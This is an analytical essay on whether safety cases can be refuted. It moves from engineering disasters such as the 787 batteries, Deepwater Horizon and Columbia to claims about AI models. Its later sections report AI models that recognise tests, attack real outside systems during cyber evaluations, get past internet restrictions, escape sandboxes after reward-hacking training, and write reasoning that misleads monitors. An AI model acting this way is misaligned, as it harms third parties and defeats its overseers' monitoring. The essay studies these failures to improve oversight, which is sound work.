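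Thales, which designed the system containing the batteries, then used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's. All three accepted GS Yuasa's assumption that a short circuit would not spread, so what looked like four separate checks depended on the same assumption.

### The Deepwater Horizon pressure tests

In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico were preparing to close off a well. To check that the cement at the bottom was keeping out oil and gas, they lowered the pressure in the drill pipe. If the pressure then rose, something was leaking in.

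On the first attempt, the crew couldn't lower the pressure fully, and it rose again. On the second and third attempts, they lowered it fully, but it still rose. They attributed this to a previously unknown "bladder effect", in which pressure in the surrounding pipe squeezed the drill pipe.

The crew then repeated the test on a smaller pipe, the kill line, where the pressure stayed low, and counted the test as a pass. It would have been valid if the two pipes had been at the same pressure, but the drill pipe's pressure stayed high throughout, which indicated a leak. The well blew out that day, killing 11 people.

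Laboratory tests of the cement had gone much the same way. The first three found the cement unstable, but people blamed the tests. The fourth was finished only after the cement was in the well.

Unlike the battery scans, the pressure tests detected the problem, but people misinterpreted the results. Rae and Alexander call repeating a test until it gives a favourable result "double dipping". Repeating a doubtful test is often sensible, but the crew needed to decide beforehand what result would make them stop and repair the well.

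### Why people work this way

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness, one of which is a strong prior belief in safety. GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in service, and none had overheated in this way. On the day of the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon's crew held a ceremony to mark seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

People also come to care more about complying with a procedure than about the danger. A team that could have examined the cement more directly was waiting on the rig, but left because the pressure tests counted as enough under a standard decision tree.

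The other two cases illustrate the remaining conditions. In 2003 the Space Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing. In 2009 and 2010, four young workers died while installing home insulation under an Australian government programme.

- Success means finding no problems. Before an earlier flight, a NASA report gave a 99% probability that no foam would come off one part of the fuel tank. The calculation left out several known losses and treated flights with no record of the foam's condition as flights without a loss. Investigators later put the chance of a loss at 10%.
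- Managers want certainty. Engineers studying *Columbia*'s damage were unsure of their analysis, but their doubts faded as the results passed up to the managers.
- The staff lack the necessary skills. The engineer who modelled the damage had used the software only twice before.
- The analysts are cut off from the people who know the work. The insulation programme invited no electricians to its consultation meeting, and two of the workers were electrocuted.
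- It is too late to fix anything. The insulation programme's officials regarded its starting date as non-negotiable.

Rae and Alexander present these causes as cautious hypotheses, which seems right because they studied only disasters and think the same conditions exist in many organisations that have not had one. To test them, someone would have to check whether safety work changes designs less often where these conditions are present.

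Rae had raised a similar question in 2014, in a mailing-list reply to Martyn Thomas about safety cases. He asked how often people had seen an analysis show that a nearly finished design was unsafe and lead to a correction. He had seen this happen only when somebody reviewed the analysis, never during the original analysis.

### Three kinds of defeater

If review changes minds, engineers need a way to organise it, such as searching for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. Suppose the shuttle company cites a report of track tests as evidence that its shuttle stops within five metres.

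- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. Yesterday the shuttle took nine metres to stop.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Nobody had calibrated the equipment that measured the distances.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. The measurements were accurate, but the shuttle was empty, and the claim also covers a full one.

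This classification helps explain what happened on the Deepwater Horizon, though Rushby doesn't find it very useful. The rising pressure was a rebutting defeater of the claim that the cement was sound. The crew answered it with an undercutting defeater, the bladder effect, which would have meant that rising pressure did not show a leak. They accepted the undercutting defeater on much weaker evidence than they demanded for the rebutting one.

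### Building confidence by removing doubts

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that engineers often deal with defeaters, or doubts about an argument, only implicitly, since they all question their own arguments as they work. In *eliminative argumentation*, they write these doubts down and try to remove them one by one. Confidence in the claim is supposed to grow as they succeed.

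The shuttle company might begin with the claim "the shuttle brakes in time for anyone in its lane" and add the doubt "unless the camera misses people in dark clothing at night". To remove this doubt, it runs 300 night trials with a dummy in a black coat. A reviewer then objects that the dummy may be easier to detect than a person. The company compares camera images of dummies and people, and the reviewer can challenge that comparison too. A branch of the argument ends when the people involved agree that no further doubt needs an answer. They can agree to stop questioning an inference if its premises and conclusion are logically equivalent.

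This method changes which evidence counts. Another 4,000 daytime trials would lengthen the safety case without removing the doubt about dark clothing. The night trials can remove it, but only if a camera with this weakness would probably have failed them. The method cannot remove doubts that nobody has thought of.

### A taxonomy of doubts

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) collects defeaters from published work to help reviewers think of more doubts. The researchers searched papers from 2004 to 2024 and often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of their own on small drones. Two of the researchers classified the defeaters independently, then agreed on seven categories. The examples in the table are based on theirs.

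| Category | Example for a small drone |
| --- | --- |
| Logical fallacy | The company infers that the battery is healthy because it has never had a fault |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected |
| Validity of evidence | The tests for maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required the self-test to check the radio |
| Structure | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
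| Adversaries | Someone jams the radio signal |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen makes the drone misidentify an obstacle |

The taxonomy could work as a checklist, but six arguments are a small sample, and Gohar and colleagues had not yet tested whether it helps reviewers. They also warn that fixed categories might discourage people from looking for new kinds of defeater.

Another problem with the last example in the table is that "unless something unforeseen happens" applies to every claim about every machine, and no test could remove it. A doubt can be as unfalsifiable as a safety claim. A useful doubt is specific about what might go wrong and where, so that someone can check whether it is justified.

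### Defeater Cards

The same team ran into this problem a year later. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard form for recording each defeater. They derived 16 things worth documenting from 46 papers, some on related subjects such as AI auditing. These include who found the defeater, which version of the system it affects, why it was dismissed, if it was, and what should make people look at it again.

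One completed card covers a drone that detects other aircraft by combining radar, a camera and radio signals. The drone's safety case had assumed that several sensors would be more reliable than one. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors, and that the drone sometimes switched back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". The other detailed example was a DNA circuit whose timing depended on assumptions its safety case had not stated. Twelve more cards were published.

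The drone card shows how the form can help a critic. It lists radar clutter as one cause of the problem, but its remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which would do nothing about radar clutter. A reader can notice the mismatch because both are on the same page. The card also includes the caveat that the drone may still miss some aircraft.

These examples show that the inventors of the cards can fill them in. Gohar and colleagues leave studies of other users to future work, so we don't yet know whether reviewers who use the cards find more flaws than reviewers who don't.

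### How to neutralise a doubt

Gohar and colleagues accept that cards won't prevent *defeater hacking*, their term for choosing, omitting or misclassifying defeaters to make a safety case look robust.

The simplest way to raise the percentage of doubts removed is to add trivial ones. Suppose the shuttle company has removed six of its eight doubts, or 75%. It then adds twelve easy ones, such as "unless the shuttle has no wheels", and removes them all in an afternoon. It can now report removing 18 of 20, or 90%, although the two that remain are still the ones about braking. A record of how serious each doubt is and what it took to remove it would make this visible.

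A company can also dismiss a doubt without evidence. If the log entry is only "wet leaves: reviewed and closed", readers can't tell whether someone tested the brakes on wet leaves or a manager closed the doubt because they disliked the question. The entry should include the name of the person who closed it, the reason and a link to the evidence. Rushby wants safety cases to keep answered doubts, along with the answers, so that later reviewers can check them.

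Finally, a company can accept a doubt as "residual", knowingly deciding to live with it. This is sometimes reasonable, because no safety case can remove every doubt. But people can later mistake an accepted doubt for evidence of safety. After foam caused what was then the largest area of tile damage on a shuttle flight, NASA recorded the problem and closed it as an "accepted risk". A later flight review relied on that record, and the review before *Columbia*'s last flight relied in part on that earlier review. For each residual doubt, the log should therefore state who accepted it, for how long, and what event would reopen it. Every later version of the safety case should also list it as a doubt.

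Recording what each doubt changed would also help. If the company has examined 200 doubts without altering the shuttle, the route or the claim, either the shuttle was very good to begin with or the examination could not find its faults.

### Does "indefeasible" mean immune?

Rushby wants the justification for a safety claim to be *indefeasible*, meaning that the people who wrote it have considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment. Taken literally, this sounds like assigning the claim a prior probability of 1, which no number of accidents could lower.

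The idea of an indefeasible justification comes from the theory of knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice looks at a clock that shows two o'clock. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true, but she would lose her reason for it if she learned that the clock had stopped. A justification is indefeasible if there is no such fact to discover, however willing the believer is to change her mind.

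The shuttle company could say that it has looked hard and expects nobody to find a reason to withdraw its claim. One good reason to withdraw the claim would refute that prediction. If the company instead says it will not withdraw the claim whatever anyone finds, it protects the claim from refutation however bad the shuttle is.

Rushby is asking for the first of these. He concedes that nobody is omniscient and that we can realistically ask only that we be unable to imagine new evidence that would change our belief. He also describes how the FAA orders corrections when faults appear in aircraft in service, and mentions that it grounded the 787 because of its batteries. He clearly expects regulators to change their assessment when they learn something new.

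Rushby's standard can make a safety case easier to refute. Suppose a company has dealt with twenty hazards and concludes that it has dealt with all of them. Rushby would also require it to claim that these twenty are the only hazards. The company would then need evidence for that claim, and a single missing hazard would refute it.

The standard's weakness is that people can't tell beforehand whether they have met it. Before the 787's batteries failed in 2013, the companies behind them might sincerely have said that they could imagine no new evidence that would change their minds. Even if the definition is sound, the label is dangerous because a company that calls its safety case indefeasible may stop looking for defeaters. Rushby himself thinks near-complete foresight is plausible only if the system and its surroundings are highly predictable. An aircraft's wing flaps may be that predictable,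 unlike a street with children and dogs.

Bloomfield and Rushby later described the standard more modestly, as requiring that no *credible* doubts remain that would change the conclusion, and that people have examined any residual doubts and made a conscious decision about them. This is easier to achieve, but it brings back the problem with "credible" hazards. If the company can decide after a collision that the doubt it ignored was not credible, its safety case can stay indefeasible forever. As with hazards, it should define beforehand which doubts count as credible.

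### The charge of confirmation bias

Leveson has argued that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret evidence in its favour. An engineer asked to argue that a shuttle is safe will naturally collect reasons to think so. Rae made a similar point on the mailing list, calling a focus on showing that something is true "antithetical" to a proper search for contrary evidence.

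Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft, found that the people who produced the Nimrod's safety case had started out believing the aircraft was safe. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". Rae and Alexander think the new name would cause confusion, but agree that it matters whether people believe their job is to demonstrate safety or to investigate it.

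Rushby calls confirmation bias the main objection to assurance cases and says the best protection is vigorous criticism by several reviewers with different points of view. Bloomfield and Rushby add that outside reviewers tend to arrive late and only occasionally, so the people writing the case should look for defeaters at every step. They also suggest writing a *countercase*, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also presents an active search for defeaters as a way to reduce the bias. Barrett and colleagues want some challengers from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

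These replies are sensible, but they describe a better way to write safety cases than many companies use. Gohar and colleagues also point out in their taxonomy paper that analysts who search for defeaters rely on their own judgement and can have the same bias. An engineer who wants the shuttle to go into service may write a countercase that challenges the safety claim no more than the safety case itself does.

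Leveson's criticism also applies well beyond safety cases. Most of the blind activities that Rae and Alexander found were tests, inspections and reviews, so abolishing safety cases would not have prevented them. Rae saw explicit safety cases as useful because they force people to consider exactly what their evidence shows.

People could test whether a search for defeaters overcomes the bias. In the same mailing-list discussion, an engineer named Paul Stachour said his company deliberately cuts wires and corrupts data in its products to see whether they detect the fault. The shuttle company could test its reviewers in a similar way by planting ten serious errors in a copy of its safety case. If the reviewers find nine, their failure to find a flaw in the real safety case is fairly good evidence that it has few errors of that kind. Finding only two would show the company, without anyone being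 hurt, that its reviews miss most such errors.

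## Claims about how an AI model is disposed to behave

Unlike a brake, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Test inputs can contain signs that they are part of a test, and a model that detects those signs may behave better than it does in ordinary use.

Claims such as "this model will not pursue harmful aims" concern a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass can sit on a shelf for fifty years without breaking, so those years are poor evidence that it is sturdy. To find out, someone has to drop it, or at least another glass of the same kind.

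The claim that a model has no harmful aims is hard to refute. If the model deletes a customer's files, its developer can reply that the model misunderstood an instruction or was too eager to finish the task. The deletion contradicts the claim only if we add a premise about which actions reveal which aims. The claim is also hard to support, because a model with harmful aims might have good reason to behave well while people are checking.

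In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its model Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous coherent goals, or that the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. Both are statements of belief, and the first depends on the second, because the company's evidence about the model's goals is worth little if the model can fake it.

### A test that the model can recognise

Suppose a safe model passes a behavioural test 95% of the time, and an unsafe model that recognises the test passes 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a pass is hardly any evidence that the model is safe. If the unsafe model doesn't recognise the test and passes only 30% of the time, the ratio is about 3.2, and a pass is stronger evidence of safety.

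The table shows how a single result should change the confidence of someone who was 90% sure that the model was safe. The middle row assumes that the unsafe model recognises half of the tests.

| Tests the unsafe model recognises | Its pass rate | Likelihood ratio for a pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 3.2 | 97% | 39% |
| Half | 60% | 1.6 | 93% | 53% |
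| All | 90% | 1.06 | 90.5% | 82% |

If an unsafe model can recognise tests, its failures become weaker evidence, as do its passes. When it recognises every test, it fails only twice as often as the safe model, so even after a failure our observer is still fairly confident that the model is safe.

Running more tests helps less than one might hope, because the results probably aren't independent. If they were, 22 passes with a ratio of 1.06 each would provide slightly more evidence than one pass with a ratio of 3.2. But if the model recognises one test by its artificial file names, it will recognise every other test with the same kind of file names, and a thousand passes may provide little more evidence than one.

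### Measuring evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's evaluation awareness as "elevated", though lower than in some other recent models. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. Its main remedy was to make the tests more realistic by running them on the company's own code in real sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It also based them on real sessions in which a model had good opportunities to undermine the company's safety work.

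More realistic tests should move the result towards the top row of the table, but we can't tell from "elevated" which row applies. We would need to estimate how often an unsafe model would recognise the tests, and how much better it would behave when it did.

Evaluators can estimate how often a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions them in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The count may be too low, because models don't write down everything that influences them. If a later model mentions tests half as often, it may recognise fewer of them or may mention fewer of those it recognises. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that it released on 1 September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning.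 The company took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may take harmful actions it would avoid if it treated the potential victims as real. In 2026 this became the standard explanation for a series of real attacks.

### The misconfiguration explanation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation.

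If this explanation is complete, we would expect models that were deliberately given internet access not to attack outsiders, and models that see clear signs that their targets are real to stop attacking.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had just run tests that bear on the first prediction. It had set a cyber security challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs the models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The runs took place from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), and the institute published its findings on 4 August, after Anthropic had given its explanation. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

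So an accidental connection cannot explain all of the 2026 incidents. How often a particular model misbehaved is less clear. The 10 runs are 8% of the total, but seven models took part (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). If the runs were divided equally among them, Mythos 5 had about 17 and took unsanctioned action in about half of them (eight or nine).

The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker version of the explanation. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and deliberately made the conditions permissive, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer would see. The attempts also failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that the institute asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".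 The runs also don't show whether the models believed their targets were real, since a model with real internet access might still assume that everything it finds there is part of the exercise.

Anthropic tested the second prediction itself in a later assessment of its own incidents. Its researchers restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs, changed the evidence in front of them, and watched whether they acted differently. The results varied by model:

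- Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Making it clearer that they were real led it to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An unreleased research model had stopped its attack when it concluded that the internet was real. In most of the reruns, however, it carried on.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

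The second prediction therefore fails for Mythos 5 in all but the clearest cases. It hardly applies to Opus 4.7, which never took its target to be simulated. Anthropic withdrew its explanation and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. It still thinks that properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents. This is consistent with the new explanation, because an open connection can be necessary for an attack without explaining why the model attacked.

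This revision does well on the three questions for judging revisions. Anthropic admitted that its earlier account was wrong, and the new one has consequences that people can check without relying on the incidents. "Biased reasoning" could still become too broad a term, since a critic can call any reasoning biased if it ends in a bad action. Anthropic's researchers guarded against this by showing the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The difference between their reading of the evidence and the original model's measures bias independently of what the model did next.

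Anthropic also suspected that its training was partly to blame. Some training tasks have flaws that let a model earn a reward by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. To test this suspicion, the company trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the same model before this training did not misbehave as much. This shows that reward hacking can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents. Researchers also searched earlier training for the origin of the biased reasoning. They found examples of it but no increase as training went on, and they could not identify a single root cause.

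Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In every case, the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They may have been harmless models that recognised a test, or reckless models that would also call the real internet a simulation. Either kind of model would produce this result, so the 30% rate is poor evidence of which kind they are. For the same reason, Anthropic was cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

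### From "very low" to "low"

In its 24 July card for Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". It changed the rating to "low rather than very low" in the 1 September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The two ratings may cover different outcomes. The July rating is for "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions by the company's models substantially enable, while the September summary gives the rating for "catastrophic harm". Every catastrophe is a significantly harmful outcome, so the risk of catastrophe can't be higher than the risk of significantly harmful outcomes. If Anthropic meant both phrases literally, its estimate rose by more than the one-word change in the rating suggests. It seems more likely that the company used the phrases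 interchangeably, but then a reader can't tell how bad an outcome has to be to count.

The two cards also describe different models, but this doesn't seem to be why the rating changed. Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber security tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company maintained in its August Risk Report that its arguments "likely still support" a "very low" rating. The outlet concluded that Anthropic was responding to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

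That distinction is hard to maintain because the incidents were new evidence about how well the company's safety checks work. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. If the checks missed one serious problem, their failure to detect others is less reassuring, even if nobody has found another.

The July rating was also vulnerable because Anthropic based much of it on assessments of earlier models. The company reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and did not appear to be worse aligned. It had based Fable 5's rating, in turn, on its April assessment of Mythos Preview. Any mistake in the April assessment could therefore carry over into both later ratings, much as one assumption about short circuits carried over into several analyses of the Boeing 787's batteries.

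The July card also mentioned cases in which Opus 5 had tried to get around restrictions, such as an early version trying to guess a password. Anthropic did not consider occasional actions "in pursuit of task success" to reflect significant risk. By that standard, the incidents it disclosed six days later should not have counted for much either, since it found that those models were also trying to complete their assigned tasks. Yet those incidents changed the rating. Either the standard was too lenient in July, or it has an unstated limit on how much damage a model can do while pursuing its task.

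Some of the evidence existed before any of these ratings. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic already had a record of that attack when it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible" in February, but nobody had found it.

The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained this incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would have had only about a 6% chance of finding all four. But a search that missed a quarter would have had about a 32% chance, and known incidents may be easier to find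 than the rest.

A search by AI is also less reliable when the model's reasoning is misleading. Anthropic found that new monitors, which read models' written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the setting as simulated.

The July card does not specify what would raise the rating to "low", and the reason given for the September change does not imply what would lower it again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic could, for example, commit to restoring "very low" only if METR finds no further incident of this severity and new models pass a test that Mythos 5 would fail. It could also state which finding would raise the rating above "low".

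The ratings would still need numbers. The July card describes the risk as "very low, but higher than" for earlier models, which shows that the risk can rise while the rating stays the same. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Someone with the transcripts could check that claim and might find it false. Readers can also calculate from it that there could be up to 1,000 such attempts in every 10 million completions, which they could not do from "very low".

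The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the public should give Anthropic credit for what it publishes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he calls some of the information in the August report alarming and notes that the company did not have to disclose it. Without such disclosures, outsiders would have much less evidence to challenge the ratings.

### "Cannot rule out"

Most hedges make a product sound safer than the evidence warrants, but one from OpenAI made its model sound less safe. According to Reuters, the company said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI classified the model at that level.

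"We cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" is almost as hard to refute as "the model should be safe". Even if testers failed a hundred times to get a dangerous result, the developer could still say that a more skilful tester might succeed. But the first statement leads to stricter controls, so it mainly causes delay and inconvenience if it is wrong, whereas other people may be hurt if the second is wrong.

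The phrase "cannot rule out" can also accurately describe what tests have shown. Anthropic used to treat a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that the model lacked the abilities needed to speed up AI research substantially. Opus 5 beat the thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so they can no longer rule those abilities out. Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience that the model does not seem close to replacing them, and on measures of how fast the company's research is progressing. Its claim that the model lacks these abilities now depends largely on judgement, and a company in that position may have to admit that it cannot rule out the danger by testing.

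Caution also has drawbacks. Anthropic notes that once the relevant safeguards are in place, knowing exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less, so it may discuss the question in less detail. This is reasonable in the short term, but if the safeguards fail, people will want to know how dangerous the model is. Safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 and expected it to block some harmless requests. Herley's asymmetry implies that years without a disaster would not show that the margin was unnecessary.

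A developer's claim that it "cannot rule out" a danger would be easier to check if the developer said what evidence would rule it out. For example, OpenAI could have named a set of tasks, a panel of outside testers and a score below which it would drop the Critical classification. It would then keep the precaution by default but lift it if the model scored below that threshold.

### Conditions for stopping training or release

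In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Test results therefore overturned at least one claim that a model was ready for release. But a developer can stop a release after a bad result without having stated beforehand which results would stop it. A threshold published before the tests would have shown whether OpenAI would have released the model if it had strayed half as often.

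Earlier that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past a restriction on internet access. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Because this condition depends on the company's own confidence, outsiders can check whether a safeguard exists but can't tell how good it has to be for OpenAI to resume training.

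OpenAI also proposed in September that developers write safety cases before training runs. A safety case written at that stage cannot cite tests of the finished model, because the model doesn't exist yet. It has to predict what will happen during training, which makes it a good place for refutation conditions. But a requirement to write a safety case doesn't supply them, since a developer could satisfy it with "we will monitor the model and respond appropriately". A developer could instead write:

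"Each week we will check 10,000 transcripts from the run. If the model has acted outside its stated limits in more than five of them, we will stop training that day and not resume until a team outside the training group has identified the cause and tested the correction. We will also plant 50 known violations in each sample. If the monitor misses more than five of these, we will treat that week's check as failed."

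The last sentence is there because a monitor that finds nothing may be a bad monitor.

Anthropic has described several decisions that such rules could replace or improve. In February 2026, it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems during that time. People made these judgements after seeing something worrying, and they may have been good ones. In other cases, staff wrongly dismissed automated monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

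After the incidents, Anthropic adopted a more definite rule for its tests. A classifier now blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if it detects a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, so nobody has to decide at that moment whether the evidence is strong enough. The company also asked outside testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, since models are more likely to stray when they can't complete a task legitimately. It wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false, as it was in July.

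It is easier to write a rule for stopping one test run than a rule for stopping the release of a model that was expensive to train. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November raises the same question as OpenAI's decisions: what result would end it?

### What safety engineers criticise

Engineers who have written safety cases for aircraft and power stations have criticised how AI researchers use them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for AI models concentrate on the moment of deployment. Under this approach, a model counts as safe because its developer looked for problems and found none. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision already made.

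Evidence that a company followed a good process is especially useful when a model may recognise tests, though it can be a poor guide to outcomes. Records of which training tasks rewarded cheating, for example, are evidence about how a bad disposition could have arisen, and they don't depend on how the model behaves during tests. Feakins and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI and Apollo Research that a training method cut the risk of *scheming*, or covertly pursuing other goals, from over 10% to under 1%. If those figures came from tests, the method may have made the model scheme less or made it better at noticing tests. Details of what the training rewarded could help distinguish these possibilities.

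However, their own example of a safety argument has the fault discussed in earlier sections. One of its claims is that the risk of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model hides its aims behind good behaviour, is "sufficiently controlled". Others are that there are "sufficient controls" during development, at deployment and afterwards. Covering the model's whole life makes the argument more complete, but a critic still needs to know what would make a control insufficient.

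Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that engineers can verify conventional flight software largely because they understand how it works in every circumstance, but that nobody has this understanding of a model that learned its behaviour from data. Developers mostly test the model by attacking it and then adjust it when it misbehaves, which Bloomfield and Rushby liken to a fox guarding a henhouse. They suggest surrounding the model with a separate *guard*, a simpler mechanism that checks its actions and can block them. Other critical systems use guards for components that nobody can fully trust.

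A developer that uses a guard can replace a claim about the model's disposition, such as "the model will not attack outside systems", with a claim about an outcome, such as "the guard blocks at least 99% of attempts to reach outside systems". Testers can check the second claim by making the attempts themselves, without knowing anything about the model's aims. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents and found that its classifiers for cyber misuse would have blocked all three, and that the classifiers limiting its coding agent's autonomous actions would have blocked two. Three known incidents are a small sample, and a capable model might look for ways around a guard. But testers could recognize a failure without having to establish what the model had intended.

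### Are predictions of catastrophe unfalsifiable?

Critics of AI companies also make predictions. The title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a prediction about AI far more capable than people. A common objection is that nobody could refute it. Nobody would be left to record the outcome if it came true, and it gives no date, so a year without a disaster is compatible with a disaster in the next. If somebody builds a very capable system and people survive, the book's supporters can say that the system wasn't capable enough to count.

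This objection is partly mistaken. The prediction is conditional, and it would be refuted if someone built such a system and people survived. Having no survivors would only prevent anyone from confirming it. The complaint about "capable enough" is stronger. To answer it, the prediction's defenders should define the level of capability beforehand, for instance by listing things the system can do.

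Even with a good definition, nobody should want to run the decisive test of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Many safety claims have the same problem, and in both cases people can test narrower claims instead. The argument for catastrophe depends on some that can be tested with existing models, such as that training often produces tendencies its designers did not intend, and that models will do harm to achieve a goal. The 2026 incidents fit both. They fit less well with the more alarming claim that models pursue goals of their own, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in its four cases. Someone who expects catastrophe could reply that today's models are too weak to show such behaviour. That may be right, but the reply is more useful if they also say at what level of capability the behaviour should appear.

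In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried out a method for assessing safety arguments by applying it to Yudkowsky and Soares's catastrophe argument. They hold that arguments need to be tied to evidence however uncertain the subject is, but that the kind of evidence varies. For a familiar system, it may consist of direct measurements, while for a system that doesn't exist yet, it may have to be support for structural and theoretical arguments. On this view, people can criticize each premise of the catastrophe argument even if nobody can test its conclusion.

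Another reply, which Mowshowitz makes in *Claude Opus 4.8*, is that "no big disaster yet" is only modest evidence against a risk that grows as models become more capable. For example, suppose one person thinks there has been no risk of catastrophe so far, and another thinks there has been a 10% risk in each of the past three years. The second person would have given a 73% chance of no catastrophe in those years, so three quiet years favour the first person's view by less than 1.4 to 1. If the second person thinks the danger begins only with future models, the quiet years don't favour either view.

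This is a fair defence of the prediction, but it also means that its supporters cannot claim much support from the record. It does not help the other side either. "AI will not cause a catastrophe" is falsifiable, but the event that would refute it would come too late to be useful. Both sides could do better by making a nearer-term prediction, such as how often next year's models will act outside their authorised scope when the models have no sign that they are being tested. Each side could write down its estimate, and they could agree on who will count.
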